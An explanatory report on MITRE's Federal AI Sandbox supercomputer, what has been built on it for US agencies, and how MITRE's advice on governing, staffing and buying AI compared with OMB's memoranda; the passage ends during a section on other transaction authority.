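# MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox and its advice on how US agencies should adopt AI

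## What the Sandbox is and how an agency uses it

The Federal AI Sandbox is a shared computing facility where US government agencies can train and test artificial intelligence systems on their own data. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, owns and operates it. Its main component is a supercomputer from the chip maker NVIDIA, which MITRE bought for about $20 million and began operating at the end of 2024. Around the same time, MITRE advised the White House on how agencies should govern, staff, buy and power AI.

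### MITRE and its research centres

MITRE began in 1958 as an offshoot of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its first product was SAGE, a computerised air defence system. It now has more than 9,000 employees and does much of its work through six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a research body that an outside organisation runs under a long-term contract with a government agency. The agency that funds the work is called the sponsor.

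The first FFRDC dates from 1948. As MITRE (2025) explains in a fact sheet on the model, the government wanted technical advice after the Second World War that it could not find among its own staff or in the private sector. There are 42 such centres today. A centre's relationship with its sponsor typically runs for at least five years, with periodic reviews. MITRE's *R&D Centers* has the current list of the six that MITRE runs:

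| Centre | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense (listed as the Department of War) |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and Commerce |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
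| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology |

By law an FFRDC may not manufacture products or compete directly with industry. Agencies show it their plans and sensitive data, and companies show it proprietary information about their products, so it would have an unfair advantage if it could also bid for the resulting contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, therefore requires an FFRDC to work in the public interest, be objective and independent, and have no organisational conflicts of interest. MITRE still has a stake in what agencies decide, because they fund its centres, but it has no AI product to sell them.

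MITRE also does not lobby, though the legal basis for this is less clear. Dave Powner, the first executive director of MITRE's Center for Data-Driven Policy, said at the Center's launch that it, like MITRE, "doesn't lobby or take political positions". He was describing how MITRE works and cited no statute. Lobbying would be hard to reconcile with the regulation's requirement of independence.

MITRE set up the Center in September 2020 to turn what its engineers had learned into advice for policymakers (MITRE, 2020). One of the first papers it planned was on fairness in AI. Between 2023 and early 2025, the Center led most of MITRE's published policy advice on AI. Some of that advice was written in reply to requests for information, which the government issues to collect written comments before it sets a policy. The Center also wrote for the teams that prepare to take office after an election.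 MITRE's *2024 Presidential Transition* offers both parties' teams recommendations on AI, cybersecurity and government management.

### The machine

MITRE (2024) announced the Sandbox on 7 May 2024, arguing that few agencies had a supercomputer or the staff to run one. On 9 October, MITRE (2024) named the Sandbox's first three projects, which were foundation models for cybersecurity, weather and public benefits. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. MITRE says the Sandbox launched in the fourth quarter of 2024 and credits its staff with building the facility within three months of the hardware's arrival.

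The supercomputer is in Ashburn, Virginia. It has 248 NVIDIA H100 chips and 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) of storage, according to MITRE's current fact sheet, *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that performs many simple calculations at once and is used to train and run most large AI models. The $20 million price comes from MITRE's 2024 fact sheet.

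MITRE paid for the machine from its own research and development budget. It first tried to install the machine in Bedford, Massachusetts, but could not supply enough electricity there, according to MITRE's summary of a Boston Globe article. Staff call the machine "Judy", after Judy Clapp, a software engineer who worked on the Whirlwind computer from 1952, joined MITRE at its founding and helped to program SAGE. She became a manager in 1961, when the company had no other female managers, according to MITRE's *Judy Clapp*.

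Early press coverage differs from MITRE's account on the system's location and GPU count. Nextgov/FCW's *NVIDIA and MITRE team up on an AI sandbox* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, reports that the hardware would go to MITRE's site in McLean, Virginia, and gives a total of 256 GPUs. MITRE later reported a different site, and its GPU count is 248. The GPU counts differ because of how the system is built. MITRE bought a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's packaged supercomputer, which is built in blocks of 32 servers with eight GPUs each, or 256 GPUs per block. In the reference design that NVIDIA (2023) published, a single-block system has one fewer server to make room for the connections of the network's management equipment, which leaves 31 servers and 248 GPUs.

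A SuperPOD differs from a room full of GPUs largely in its network. Training a large model splits the work across many chips, which must exchange results after every step, so a slow link delays them all. The H100s inside each server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second. The servers are linked by InfiniBand, a fast type of network, with eight links per server at 400 gigabits a second each. A separate network carries data from shared storage to each server at 40 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA rates each server's power use at 10.2 kilowatts in its SuperPOD FAQ, so Judy's 31 servers can draw about 316 kilowatts, not counting cooling, storage and switches.

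Judy is the largest part of the Sandbox, which also includes older NVIDIA hardware and smaller GPU clusters where users can stage and test their work before it goes to the main machine. MITRE also hosts open-source AI models, so an agency can try an existing model without training anything. NVIDIA's customer case study, *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good*, reports that the SuperPOD has 300 times the performance of MITRE's previous AI computers. The case study doesn't identify the older machines or the test behind the comparison, so the number is hard to use.

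### What "an exaFLOP of 8-bit compute" amounts to

MITRE advertises the machine's speed as "an exaFLOP of 8-bit AI compute", meaning a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A computer can store a number in 64, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them in the same time, so the machine's speed would be lower with 16-bit or 64-bit numbers. AI models still work well with less exact numbers, and the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of a model to the next.

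The figure also assumes sparsity, meaning that a fixed share of the model's numbers are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) at 8 bits "with sparsity" and notes that the speed halves without it. Developers can add this pattern to a finished model, but ordinary training does not produce it. The table multiplies one chip's peak speed by 248. The 64-bit value comes from *H100*, a page on the same chip from Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service.

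| Type of arithmetic | One H100 (teraFLOPS) | 248 H100s (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 0.98 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 0.49 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 0.25 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 0.017 |

MITRE's exaFLOP figure is therefore correct to within two per cent, but only in the most favourable row of the table. Conventional scientific supercomputers are ranked on 64-bit performance, where Judy's peak is about a sixtieth of an exaFLOP. Judy is therefore not comparable to the "exascale" machines in the national laboratories.

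For an agency the useful question is how long a job takes. Suppose that MITRE trains a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Assume 16-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Utilisation is the speed that a machine achieves in practice, divided by the speed on the specification sheet. It always falls well short of 100 per cent, and engineers have to work hard to keep it up as chips get faster and jobs spread over more of them, a point made in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The calculation then runs as follows:

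1. Peak speed: 248 chips × 989 × 10^12 operations a second = 2.45 × 10^17 a second.
2. Speed in practice: 40 per cent of that, or 9.8 × 10^16 a second.
3. Work done in a day of 86,400 seconds: 8.5 × 10^21 operations.
4. Size of the job: 6 × 7 × 10^9 parameters × 2 × 10^12 tokens = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.
5. Time: 8.4 × 10^22 ÷ 8.5 × 10^21 = about ten days.

The 6 in the fourth step is a standard rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The result depends on the assumptions. The run takes about 13 days at 30 per cent utilisation, and about 40 days with a quarter of the machine.

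Adapting an existing model takes far less computation. Training a 70-billion-parameter open model further on a billion tokens of an agency's own documents would take 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or a little over an hour on the whole machine under the same assumptions. Text also needs little storage. Two trillion tokens take up roughly 8 terabytes, less than a thousandth of Judy's 9 petabytes, so that capacity matters mainly for satellite images, weather records and network logs.

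The general-purpose models of the leading AI companies are at the other end of the scale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A run of 10^26 operations would take Judy about 32 years. That figure is a ceiling, and some of those models needed much less, but even a run a tenth of that size would take more than three years. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of just under 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 16,000 times as many as MITRE.

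The Sandbox suits specialised models, both new ones of modest size trained on data that only government holds and existing ones that an agency wants to adapt or test. In May 2024 Nextgov/FCW listed "training frontier models" among MITRE's immediate uses for the machine. The hardware was never large enough for that if "frontier" meant general models to rival the best commercial ones. The ambition is more reasonable in a narrow field where few others have the data, and MITRE's *Federal AI Sandbox* describes the purpose in similar terms, as work on government problems "where commercial incentives may be lacking".

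### How an agency gets in

Agencies can use the Sandbox through existing contracts with any of the six FFRDCs, according to both of MITRE's 2024 announcements. The Social Security Administration, for example, could get access through the Center for Enterprise Modernization, which it co-sponsors. A sponsor therefore doesn't have to buy computing time separately, which can require a tender.

Next the agency brings a problem and the relevant data. Government records are seldom ready for a model to learn from, so much of the early work is cleaning, labelling and converting them. In an interview for IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox*, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, spoke of a "white glove service for the data engineering". MITRE's engineers will do this work for an agency that cannot, and they may well help a small agency more than the chips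 do.

The agency can then submit jobs, such as training a small model on the data it has supplied. On a SuperPOD, jobs go to Slurm, a program that queues them and assigns GPUs as they become free. An agency with less expertise can leave more of the work to MITRE. MITRE leads some projects from the start. Clancy said, for example, that it was asking several agencies for data so that it could train its cybersecurity model itself.

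Work in the Sandbox produces a prototype, which the agency tests against its own needs. Beth Meinert, who heads MITRE's work for civilian agencies, describes the sequence as incubating a use case, determining its value to the agency's mission and then speeding it into operation. A negative result is also useful, because the agency learns that an idea does not work before buying anything.

If the prototype works, the agency moves it to its own systems or to a commercial supplier. Clancy told IT Brew that by then agencies would "know exactly what they want to go buy" and how large a system to order. This move fits the FFRDC rules, because if MITRE hosted finished applications for years, it would begin to resemble the cloud companies it may not compete with. The boundary is unclear, however, because MITRE also describes deploying AI in the Sandbox in its fact sheets and has set no public limit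 on how long an application may stay there.

Agencies with no MITRE contract are left out of the Sandbox. In the May 2024 announcement, Clancy spoke of computing power "available to any agency", but the same text describes a narrower access route, and the current fact sheet lists access for "all federal sponsors of MITRE". The six centres cover a large part of the government, including defence, health, tax, veterans' services and aviation. MITRE offers small independent agencies that the centres don't cover an email address and an invitation to collaborate. MITRE's newsletter *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026) calls the Sandbox a place for "government and industry" but doesn't explain how a company would apply.

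### Which data, at what price

The Sandbox is approved for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which is government data that is sensitive but not secret, such as personal records or details of critical infrastructure. The approval seems to have come after the launch. In 2024 MITRE was planning a security upgrade for the following year, to level 2 of a "cybersecurity maturity model". This is apparently the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, in which level 2 is the usual standard for handling CUI. By March 2026 MITRE said the Sandbox had CUI approval, but did not name the body that granted it.

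An agency should assume that classified data cannot go onto Judy until MITRE states otherwise. In its own fact sheets, MITRE mentions nothing more sensitive than CUI. NVIDIA, in its case study, credits the platform with "the security necessary for controlled and classified information", but that sentence covers the whole Sandbox, including older clusters, and may refer to separate systems or to an intention.

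Agencies share the machine, and MITRE has not publicly explained how it keeps their data separate. NVIDIA warns that the SuperPOD is "explicitly not designed for multi-tenant environments", in which the operator must isolate separate customers' work on the same hardware. It is meant for many users within one organisation. MITRE can argue that it is that organisation, since it runs the system and its engineers handle much of the data, though the data belong to different agencies and are under different legal restrictions.

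MITRE's fact sheets and announcements also don't give a price or a rule for dividing time among users. Sponsors share the machine with MITRE's own researchers, according to Manchenton's *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox*. Running continuously, 248 GPUs supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. The ten-day training run above would use about 59,000 of them, so at most 36 or 37 runs of that size would fit into a year if nobody used the machine for anything else. Assuming MITRE spreads the $20 million purchase over five years, the hardware costs about $1.84 per GPU-hour at full use, or roughly $110,000 for the ten-day run. Electricity, floor space and the engineers' time would add to that, and an agency would have to ask MITRE how much of these costs it would be charged.

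## What has been built on the Sandbox

MITRE has published two substantial pieces of work from the Sandbox, a detailed weather data set called Weather 1K and a study of how to train AI on satellite images. It has also announced models for cybersecurity and public benefits, without giving test results for either. MITRE cites no evaluation by a federal agency in its announcements, fact sheets or papers on these projects.

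| Project | Published so far | Measured results | Known user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | A data set covering the continental US | No accuracy figures | The Weather Company, for research |
| Satellite imagery | A research paper | Error during training only | None named |
| Cybersecurity | Plans | None | None named |
| Public benefits | Plans | None | None named |
| Aviation language | A benchmark, with no stated link to the Sandbox | No scores in the announcement | None named |

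### Weather

MITRE originally aimed to improve weather forecasting at sea. In October 2024, Clancy told an NVIDIA conference that forecasts were good over land but less reliable over water, and that most of the satellite data collected there went unused, MeriTalk reported. He wanted forecasts as local as a ZIP code, which would help cargo ships and give better warning of extreme weather.

NVIDIA names the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its National Weather Service as partners in this work. The team combines existing forecasting models with satellite data and ocean measurements, using NVIDIA's weather simulation platform, Earth-2. It aims to forecast weather over water in 1-kilometre detail and as accurately as over land. Neither NVIDIA nor MITRE has given figures showing how close the team is to that goal.

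Weather 1K is the weather product that MITRE has described most fully. The Weather Company (2026), a commercial forecaster, announced on 23 April that it had licensed the data set. Weather 1K divides the continental United States into 1-kilometre squares and estimates the weather above each one, up to 62,000 feet, every ten minutes. The estimates include wind, temperature, pressure and reflectivity (the strength of radar echoes, which indicates rain). The data set takes up about 7 petabytes.

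Weather 1K is a dataset for training AI forecasting models. Such a model typically learns from a long record of past weather on a grid to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. It can't learn detail that is missing from the record, so a model with a 1-kilometre grid needs a record at about that scale.

No network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere that finely. MITRE started from public weather data and filled in the detail with simulation software, including AceCAST, a weather model from TempoQuest. Much of the fine detail in Weather 1K must therefore be simulated, and an AI model trained on it could also learn the simulation's errors. TempoQuest's *AceCAST™ powers high-resolution AI weather modeling used in landmark Weather 1K dataset* (2026) confirms AceCAST's role but gives no details of the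 method.

The job took 345,000 GPU-hours, according to Trifiletti in *Advancing AI-Based Forecasts for Wildfire Management*. That is about 58 days on all 248 of Judy's GPUs, or roughly $635,000 at the hardware cost of $1.84 per GPU-hour estimated above. The full data set would fill more than three quarters of Judy's storage.

Researchers from MITRE and The Weather Company "carefully evaluated" the first version of Weather 1K, according to the April announcement. The two organizations did not publish the method, any accuracy figures or the years the data cover. A convincing test would compare the dataset with readings from weather stations that MITRE had not used to build it. Another could check whether a model trained on Weather 1K forecasts better than one trained on coarser data.

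The Weather Company plans to use the Weather 1K data set in research on its forecasting system, GRAF, and hopes to develop the first AI forecasting system with a 1-kilometre grid. It has not announced that its public forecasts use Weather 1K. MITRE (2026) describes the data set as "publicly available", although The Weather Company needed a licence, and the announcement doesn't include the licence terms.

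MITRE has also built Ponderosa, a tool that forecasts wind for wildfire managers. It supplements existing weather models with finer detail on how terrain and local climate affect the wind, and officials can view the results on a map. Trifiletti does not name any agency that uses it or compare its forecasts with measured winds. In the April announcement, MITRE and The Weather Company describe wildfire forecasting with Weather 1K as work in progress with unnamed federal agencies.

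### NOAA's own AI forecasts

NOAA put three AI-based global forecasting systems into operation in December 2025, and there is no sign that the Sandbox had any part in them. NOAA started from Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and trained it further on its own weather records. The agency's release, reproduced in ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, credits NOAA's laboratories and weather centres, along with universities and private companies, but doesn't mention MITRE. Neither does *What is Project EAGLE?*, NOAA's description of the research programme behind the systems.

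The simplest of the three, AIGFS, produces a single 16-day forecast four times a day. AIGEFS produces a set of 31 forecasts, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting conditions and versions of the model. Forecasters use the spread between these forecasts to judge how uncertain the outlook is. HGEFS combines those 31 forecasts with 31 from NOAA's conventional system, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics.

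NOAA has published far more about how well these systems work than MITRE has about Weather 1K. AIGFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than its conventional counterpart, and HGEFS beats both AIGEFS and the conventional ensemble on most major measures. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that AIGEFS provides an extra day of useful forecasts over the conventional ensemble, but an abstract from NOAA (2025) describes the two as comparable in performance.

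NOAA also acknowledged in its December release that the first version of AIGFS was worse than the conventional system at predicting cyclone intensity, but its *Change Log* describes the two as comparable on this measure. NOAA says an update on 27 July 2026 significantly improved these forecasts.

An AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of a conventional one and takes about 40 minutes. Part of the saving may come from AIGFS's coarser grid, which has squares about 28 kilometres wide, compared with 13 kilometres in the conventional system. At equal resolution, AIGEFS needs about 9 per cent of the resources of the conventional ensemble. These figures cover only running the models. According to TechSpot, NOAA scientist Kleist cautioned that the energy savings don't account for training.

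One AIGFS grid square covers the same area as nearly 800 squares in Weather 1K, so AIGFS cannot show how wind moves through a single valley. NOAA is also developing finer regional models, including Nested-EAGLE, which has a grid of about 6 or 15 kilometres over the continental United States. Weather 1K might help train such models, but NOAA mentions no plan to use it.

### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity project is for security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for intrusions. Analysts often have to combine records from several parts of the network to tell whether an attacker has got in. Clancy estimated in 2024 that the United States had about half a million unfilled cybersecurity jobs, and hoped AI could take over some of this work.

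MITRE planned to begin by recording an analyst's daily work, including the tools used and the order of the steps. It would then train a language model to follow the work and recommend the next step. Later it would turn the model into an agent that operates the same tools. Clancy told IT Brew that one analyst could eventually manage ten such agents, and that small companies might be able to afford a defence they now lack.

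Network logs are long streams of machine-generated records, and Clancy said the open-source models of the time could not interpret them in raw form. MITRE therefore wanted specialised models that "speak native cyber", but in October 2024 it was still seeking the network data to train them.

MITRE reported in 2025 that the Sandbox was already being used to train models to help defend critical infrastructure. It gave no model names, sizes or test results, and did not identify any agency that had supplied data. General-purpose models have become much better at using software tools since Clancy made his argument. An agency considering MITRE's model should ask for a comparison with a current commercial model on the same logs, counting both missed intrusions and false alarms.

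### Public benefits

For the benefits project, MITRE (2024) proposed to turn "millions of pages" of law, regulations and agency policy into tools for government staff. The rules are complex and often conflict, so staff can spend a long time working out which ones apply to a claim. Clancy mentioned the Social Security Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Internal Revenue Service as agencies with this problem. A model that found the relevant rules quickly could shorten the wait for a decision. NVIDIA adds that the models would analyse data from several departments and could reduce fraud.

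MITRE called this a new foundation model, but the amount of text suggests that adapting an existing one would make more sense. If there are 5 million pages with 700 tokens each, the total is 3.5 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the 2 trillion in the training example above. Under the same assumptions, Judy could further train a 70-billion-parameter model on all of it in about four hours.

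Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The harder task is to make sure the model applies the current rule, detects when two rules conflict and refers doubtful cases to a person. A wrong answer could cost someone a payment they are entitled to. MITRE has not published error rates, processing times or the results of a trial with claims staff. Neither MITRE nor NVIDIA has named an agency that uses the tools.

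### Satellite imagery

The imagery project is the best documented. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) used the Sandbox to study whether AI models for satellite images improve more with extra images or with greater size, and reported the work in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*. All the researchers work for MITRE, which supported the project from its internal research budget.

The data set consists of more than a million images from Maxar, a commercial satellite company, most of them taken between 2020 and 2024. It contains over a quadrillion (10^15) pixels, about ten times as many as the largest earlier data set it was compared with. Each pixel covers between 0.3 and 1.2 metres of ground. The images exclude the United States because of limits on collection, which could matter to an agency that wants to use the models there.

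The team trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. One training method hides some of the patches and has the model reconstruct them, which requires no labels. Another teaches the model to outline and classify objects such as buildings and roads. The team generated labels for this second method automatically from OpenStreetMap, a public map of the world, and accepted that some would be wrong where the map was sparse or out of date.

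To measure the effect of more data, they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on six collections of increasing size, beginning with 5,000 images. They tracked the loss, a measure of the model's error, on images kept out of training. About half of the runs stalled early with a high loss. The researchers excluded three runs and fitted a curve to the other three, in which *N* is the number of images:

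loss ∝ *N*^(−0.03)

On this curve, doubling the number of images reduces the loss by about 2 per cent, and increasing it tenfold reduces the loss by about 7 per cent. The curve fits the three successful runs closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but R² falls to 0.18 when all six runs are included. Three points are too few to establish a general law. Wickrema and colleagues plan to repeat the failed runs with different random starting values.

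Four models, ranging from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters, reached nearly the same loss on the same data. Wickrema and colleagues conclude that data, rather than model size, limited performance, but they acknowledge that the larger models may not have trained for long enough. Every model received the same amount of training, and large models usually need more.

The paper recommends collecting more varied images, including radar and other sensor types, before paying for a larger model. That seems sensible, since adding more images of the same kind reduced the loss only a little. The paper also found that processing more images at once did not speed up the early stages of training, and that short trial runs could identify unstable settings before they wasted much computing time. An agency could use both findings to plan its own training runs. Where the paper gives a GPU count, the experiments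 used 8 or 32 at a time, at most about an eighth of Judy's GPUs.

The researchers measured the loss but did not test the finished models on practical tasks, such as finding damaged buildings after a storm. They recommend such tests as future work. A lower loss often leads to better performance on real tasks, but how much an agency would benefit is unknown.

### Aviation language

In March 2026, MITRE listed "understanding aerospace language" among the Sandbox's uses but did not describe the project. MITRE had worked on the subject before Judy existed. *AviationGPT* (2023) presents a language model for aviation that MITRE developed with its own research money.

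In September 2025, MITRE and the Federal Aviation Administration introduced ALUE, a benchmark that tests how well language models handle aerospace text (MITRE, 2025). Users can test open-source or specialised models and add their own data. MITRE plans harder tasks, such as reading airspace boundaries from a chart or finding the correct flap and thrust settings in an aircraft manual. The announcement contains no scores. It also doesn't mention the Sandbox, and organisations can run ALUE on their own computers.

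Researchers elsewhere built a similar benchmark because general tests don't show whether a model reasons safely about aviation. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) has 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations and aviation regulations. MITRE could use either benchmark to evaluate an aviation model trained on Judy, but it has not published any such evaluation.

### Awards, vendor claims and the agencies' silence

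The Sandbox won CIO 100 awards, which honour the use of technology to deliver business value, in 2025 and 2026. The first recognised MITRE for setting up the facility. After the second, Manchenton wrote that the Sandbox had been used to train foundation models and host "experimental use cases" in weather, benefits, infrastructure and imagery. MITRE's articles on the awards give no figures for money or time saved or accuracy gained, and the awards themselves are not evidence that agencies have benefited.

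NVIDIA's case study needs more caution because NVIDIA sold MITRE the machine. Its list of results includes the 300-fold increase in performance, which describes the hardware, not the quality of any model. It also credits the cybersecurity model with "enhancing threat analysis across 190 nations" but doesn't explain what the model did there or who used it. The list also includes support for "thousands of researchers", but a quotation from MITRE's Alex Philp indicates that these are MITRE's own staff. NVIDIA also says MITRE uses Judy to train AI for underwater vehicles and tests the vehicles in a tank, but it reports no results.

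Neither company's account includes statements from the agencies. FedScoop's *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox will focus on critical infrastructure, weather modeling* covered the first three projects in 2024 but quoted no agency official on plans to use the machine. MITRE's 2026 fact sheet quotes only its own executives. The FAA and MITRE jointly announced ALUE, but the only official quoted, Kerry Buckley, runs MITRE's aviation research centre.

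## MITRE's advice on governing, staffing and buying AI, and what government did

An agency with a working prototype from the Sandbox still needs someone with the authority to approve it, staff who can run it and often a contract with a supplier. MITRE advised the White House on all three through its Center for Data-Driven Policy between December 2023 and March 2025. MITRE (2023) commented on governance and staffing in a response to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding rules for how agencies use and buy AI. MITRE (2024) sent OMB a second response, on buying AI, in April 2024.

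OMB issued four memoranda on using and buying AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) set rules for using AI in March 2024, and M-24-18, on buying it, followed that September. The next administration replaced both on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; reproduced in AGORA, 2025) now covers use, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers buying.

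| MITRE's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Use existing boards where possible | Partly adopted |
| Define the Chief AI Officer's authority | Partly adopted |
| Treat senior executive rank as a goal | Not adopted |
| Judge AI against current practice | Partly adopted |
| Protect staff who took due care | Not adopted |
| Start with low-risk uses, guided by a maturity assessment | Partly adopted |
| Plan for four groups of staff | Partly adopted |
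| Run government-wide workforce programmes | Adopted |
| Do not treat AI as an ordinary purchase | Partly adopted |
| Extend other transactions and Tradewinds beyond defence | Not adopted |
| Certify contracting staff in AI | Partly adopted |
| Require a list of components and training data | Partly adopted |
| Negotiate data rights | Adopted |

A match between MITRE's advice and OMB's policy does not prove that MITRE influenced OMB. OMB's reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), reports 208 submissions and discusses them by theme. Some of MITRE's recommendations were already in the draft, an executive order or law when MITRE made them.

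### Governance

OMB wanted each large agency to have an AI governance board of senior officials to oversee its use of AI. MITRE argued that an agency should create a new board only if it would add significant value. A dedicated board would give AI more attention, but could duplicate the work of existing boards for data, IT or privacy. An existing board already has staff and working relationships, but may lack AI expertise or put other business first.

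The draft allowed agencies to use existing boards, but only with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. MITRE warned that this condition could rule out many existing boards. Young kept it and reserved the chair for the agency's deputy secretary or equivalent. OMB moved closer to MITRE's view in 2025. According to AGORA's copy of M-25-21, agencies must try to use existing governance processes "whenever possible" to avoid extra bureaucracy.

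MITRE also found the draft vague about what a Chief AI Officer could decide. It asked OMB for a short list of core powers that each agency could adapt. The officer would have a say in AI spending but no separate AI budget, since MITRE wanted AI projects to go through the agency's normal investment process.

Young gave these officers 21 responsibilities. They could also waive a safeguard for a particular system, or rule that a system on OMB's list of presumed high-risk uses did not belong there, but they could not delegate either decision. Some commenters thought the waivers gave officers too much discretion, so OMB required yearly certification and a public summary of each one. The officers only advised on money. Otherwise, M-24-10 required agencies to give them "the necessary authority", which left much of MITRE's question to each agency.

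OMB rejected MITRE's advice on the rank of Chief AI Officers. OMB's draft required those at large agencies to be senior executives or equivalent. MITRE doubted that agencies could quickly find such senior people with enough AI experience, and proposed making the rank a goal with a deadline. OMB kept the requirement in 2024 and 2025, although it lowered the minimum grade at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14 on the federal pay scale. There is a reasonable case for OMB's choice, since a junior officer would find it hard to stop a senior colleague's project, and an agency short of candidates could appoint its existing chief information officer if that person had significant AI expertise.

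MITRE next recommended judging AI by how much it improves on current practice, not by how close it comes to perfection. Suppose that staff wrongly reject 8 per cent of benefit claims and an AI system would wrongly reject 5 per cent. The system would pass MITRE's test. But the average could hide a much higher error rate for one group of claimants, so MITRE also recommended monitoring results separately for different groups.

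Young required agencies to assess the benefits and risks of any AI that affects people's rights or safety. If an agency could not quantify the benefits, it had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Agencies also had to check AI that affects rights for significant disparities between demographic groups. These rules include the kind of comparisons MITRE wanted, but not its general test. Other commenters had asked for comparisons with non-AI options for the opposite reason, because they feared that OMB was pushing agencies towards AI.

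MITRE also wanted protection for staff who took due care over an AI project that went badly. It argued that officials would otherwise remain too cautious, but did not say what the protection should be. OMB added no such protection. In M-25-21, it told agencies to let their heads delegate accountability for accepting risk, which may speed up decisions but can also leave a more junior official answerable for a failure.

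For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, MITRE proposed a "crawl, walk, run" approach with three phases:

1. **Assess.** The agency rates its current position and its goal using MITRE's AI Maturity Model. The model covers six areas: governance and strategy, responsible use, organisation, technology, data, and performance.
2. **Strategize.** It chooses uses that address important problems, then plans the necessary changes to jobs, processes and computer systems.
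3. **Enact.** It runs projects in sequence, from experiment to prototype to full operation, and expands those that show value.

An agency might begin by using AI to summarize meeting notes. It could then adapt a language model to search its own documents, and much later use one to help plan operations. Early successes would build staff confidence while mistakes would still do little harm.

OMB first gave large agencies a year to publish an AI strategy that included an assessment of their AI maturity. M-25-21 later set the deadline at 180 days. OMB did not require agencies to use MITRE's maturity model or follow MITRE's sequence of projects, though M-24-10 encouraged pilots and limited releases. OMB's draft already mentioned AI maturity, and some commenters asked OMB to remove the term.

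MITRE had more at stake in its advice on coordination. It urged OMB to create a lasting link between White House policymakers and the agencies, and listed an FFRDC as one possible form. MITRE operates FFRDCs, so it could have gained work from that option. OMB relied on an interagency council instead.

### Workforce

MITRE recommended that agencies plan separately for four groups of staff:

- end-users, whose work AI directly affects
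- technical practitioners, such as developers and data scientists
- non-technical practitioners, such as project managers, buyers and risk managers
- everyone else, who needs a basic understanding of AI

The third group, which is easy to overlook, includes contracting officers, who don't need to train a model but do need to know what test results to demand from a vendor. Young required a plan for recruiting and training practitioners and for teaching AI literacy to non-practitioners. OMB kept this simpler division between practitioners and non-practitioners in 2025.

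MITRE also criticised the draft for naming no government-wide workforce programmes. M-24-10 included a government-wide hiring playbook and a role for the AI Talent Task Force, which coordinated recruitment across agencies. Both fit MITRE's advice, but the task force came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, more than a month before MITRE's response. M-25-21 directs agencies to annual government-wide AI training from OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency.

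### Buying AI

MITRE told OMB that one of the biggest mistakes an agency could make was to buy AI the way it buys everything else. It wanted contracting staff to treat standard practices as "guides, not rules". For example, an agency could describe the result it needed and let companies propose how to achieve it, or have them demonstrate working systems before it chose one. MITRE also warned against choosing vendors only on their record with government, since that would exclude most newcomers.

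OMB did write separate guidance for AI purchases, but a 2022 law had already required it to address AI contracts. OECD (2026) describes three themes in M-25-22: a competitive American market, careful spending with attention to performance and risk, and cooperation among the officials involved in a purchase. The guidance works within the existing procurement system, which is a smaller change than the "blank slate" MITRE had proposed.

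#### Other transactions and Tradewinds

MITRE's most ambitious proposal was wider use of other transaction authority, a legal power to sign research and prototype agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under these agreements, the agency and the company can negotiate price, data and security terms that suit the project. MITRE argued that ordinary contracts move too slowly for the technology and deter small AI companies with paperwork and demands for data rights. It expected simpler agreements to attract more companies and so increase competition.

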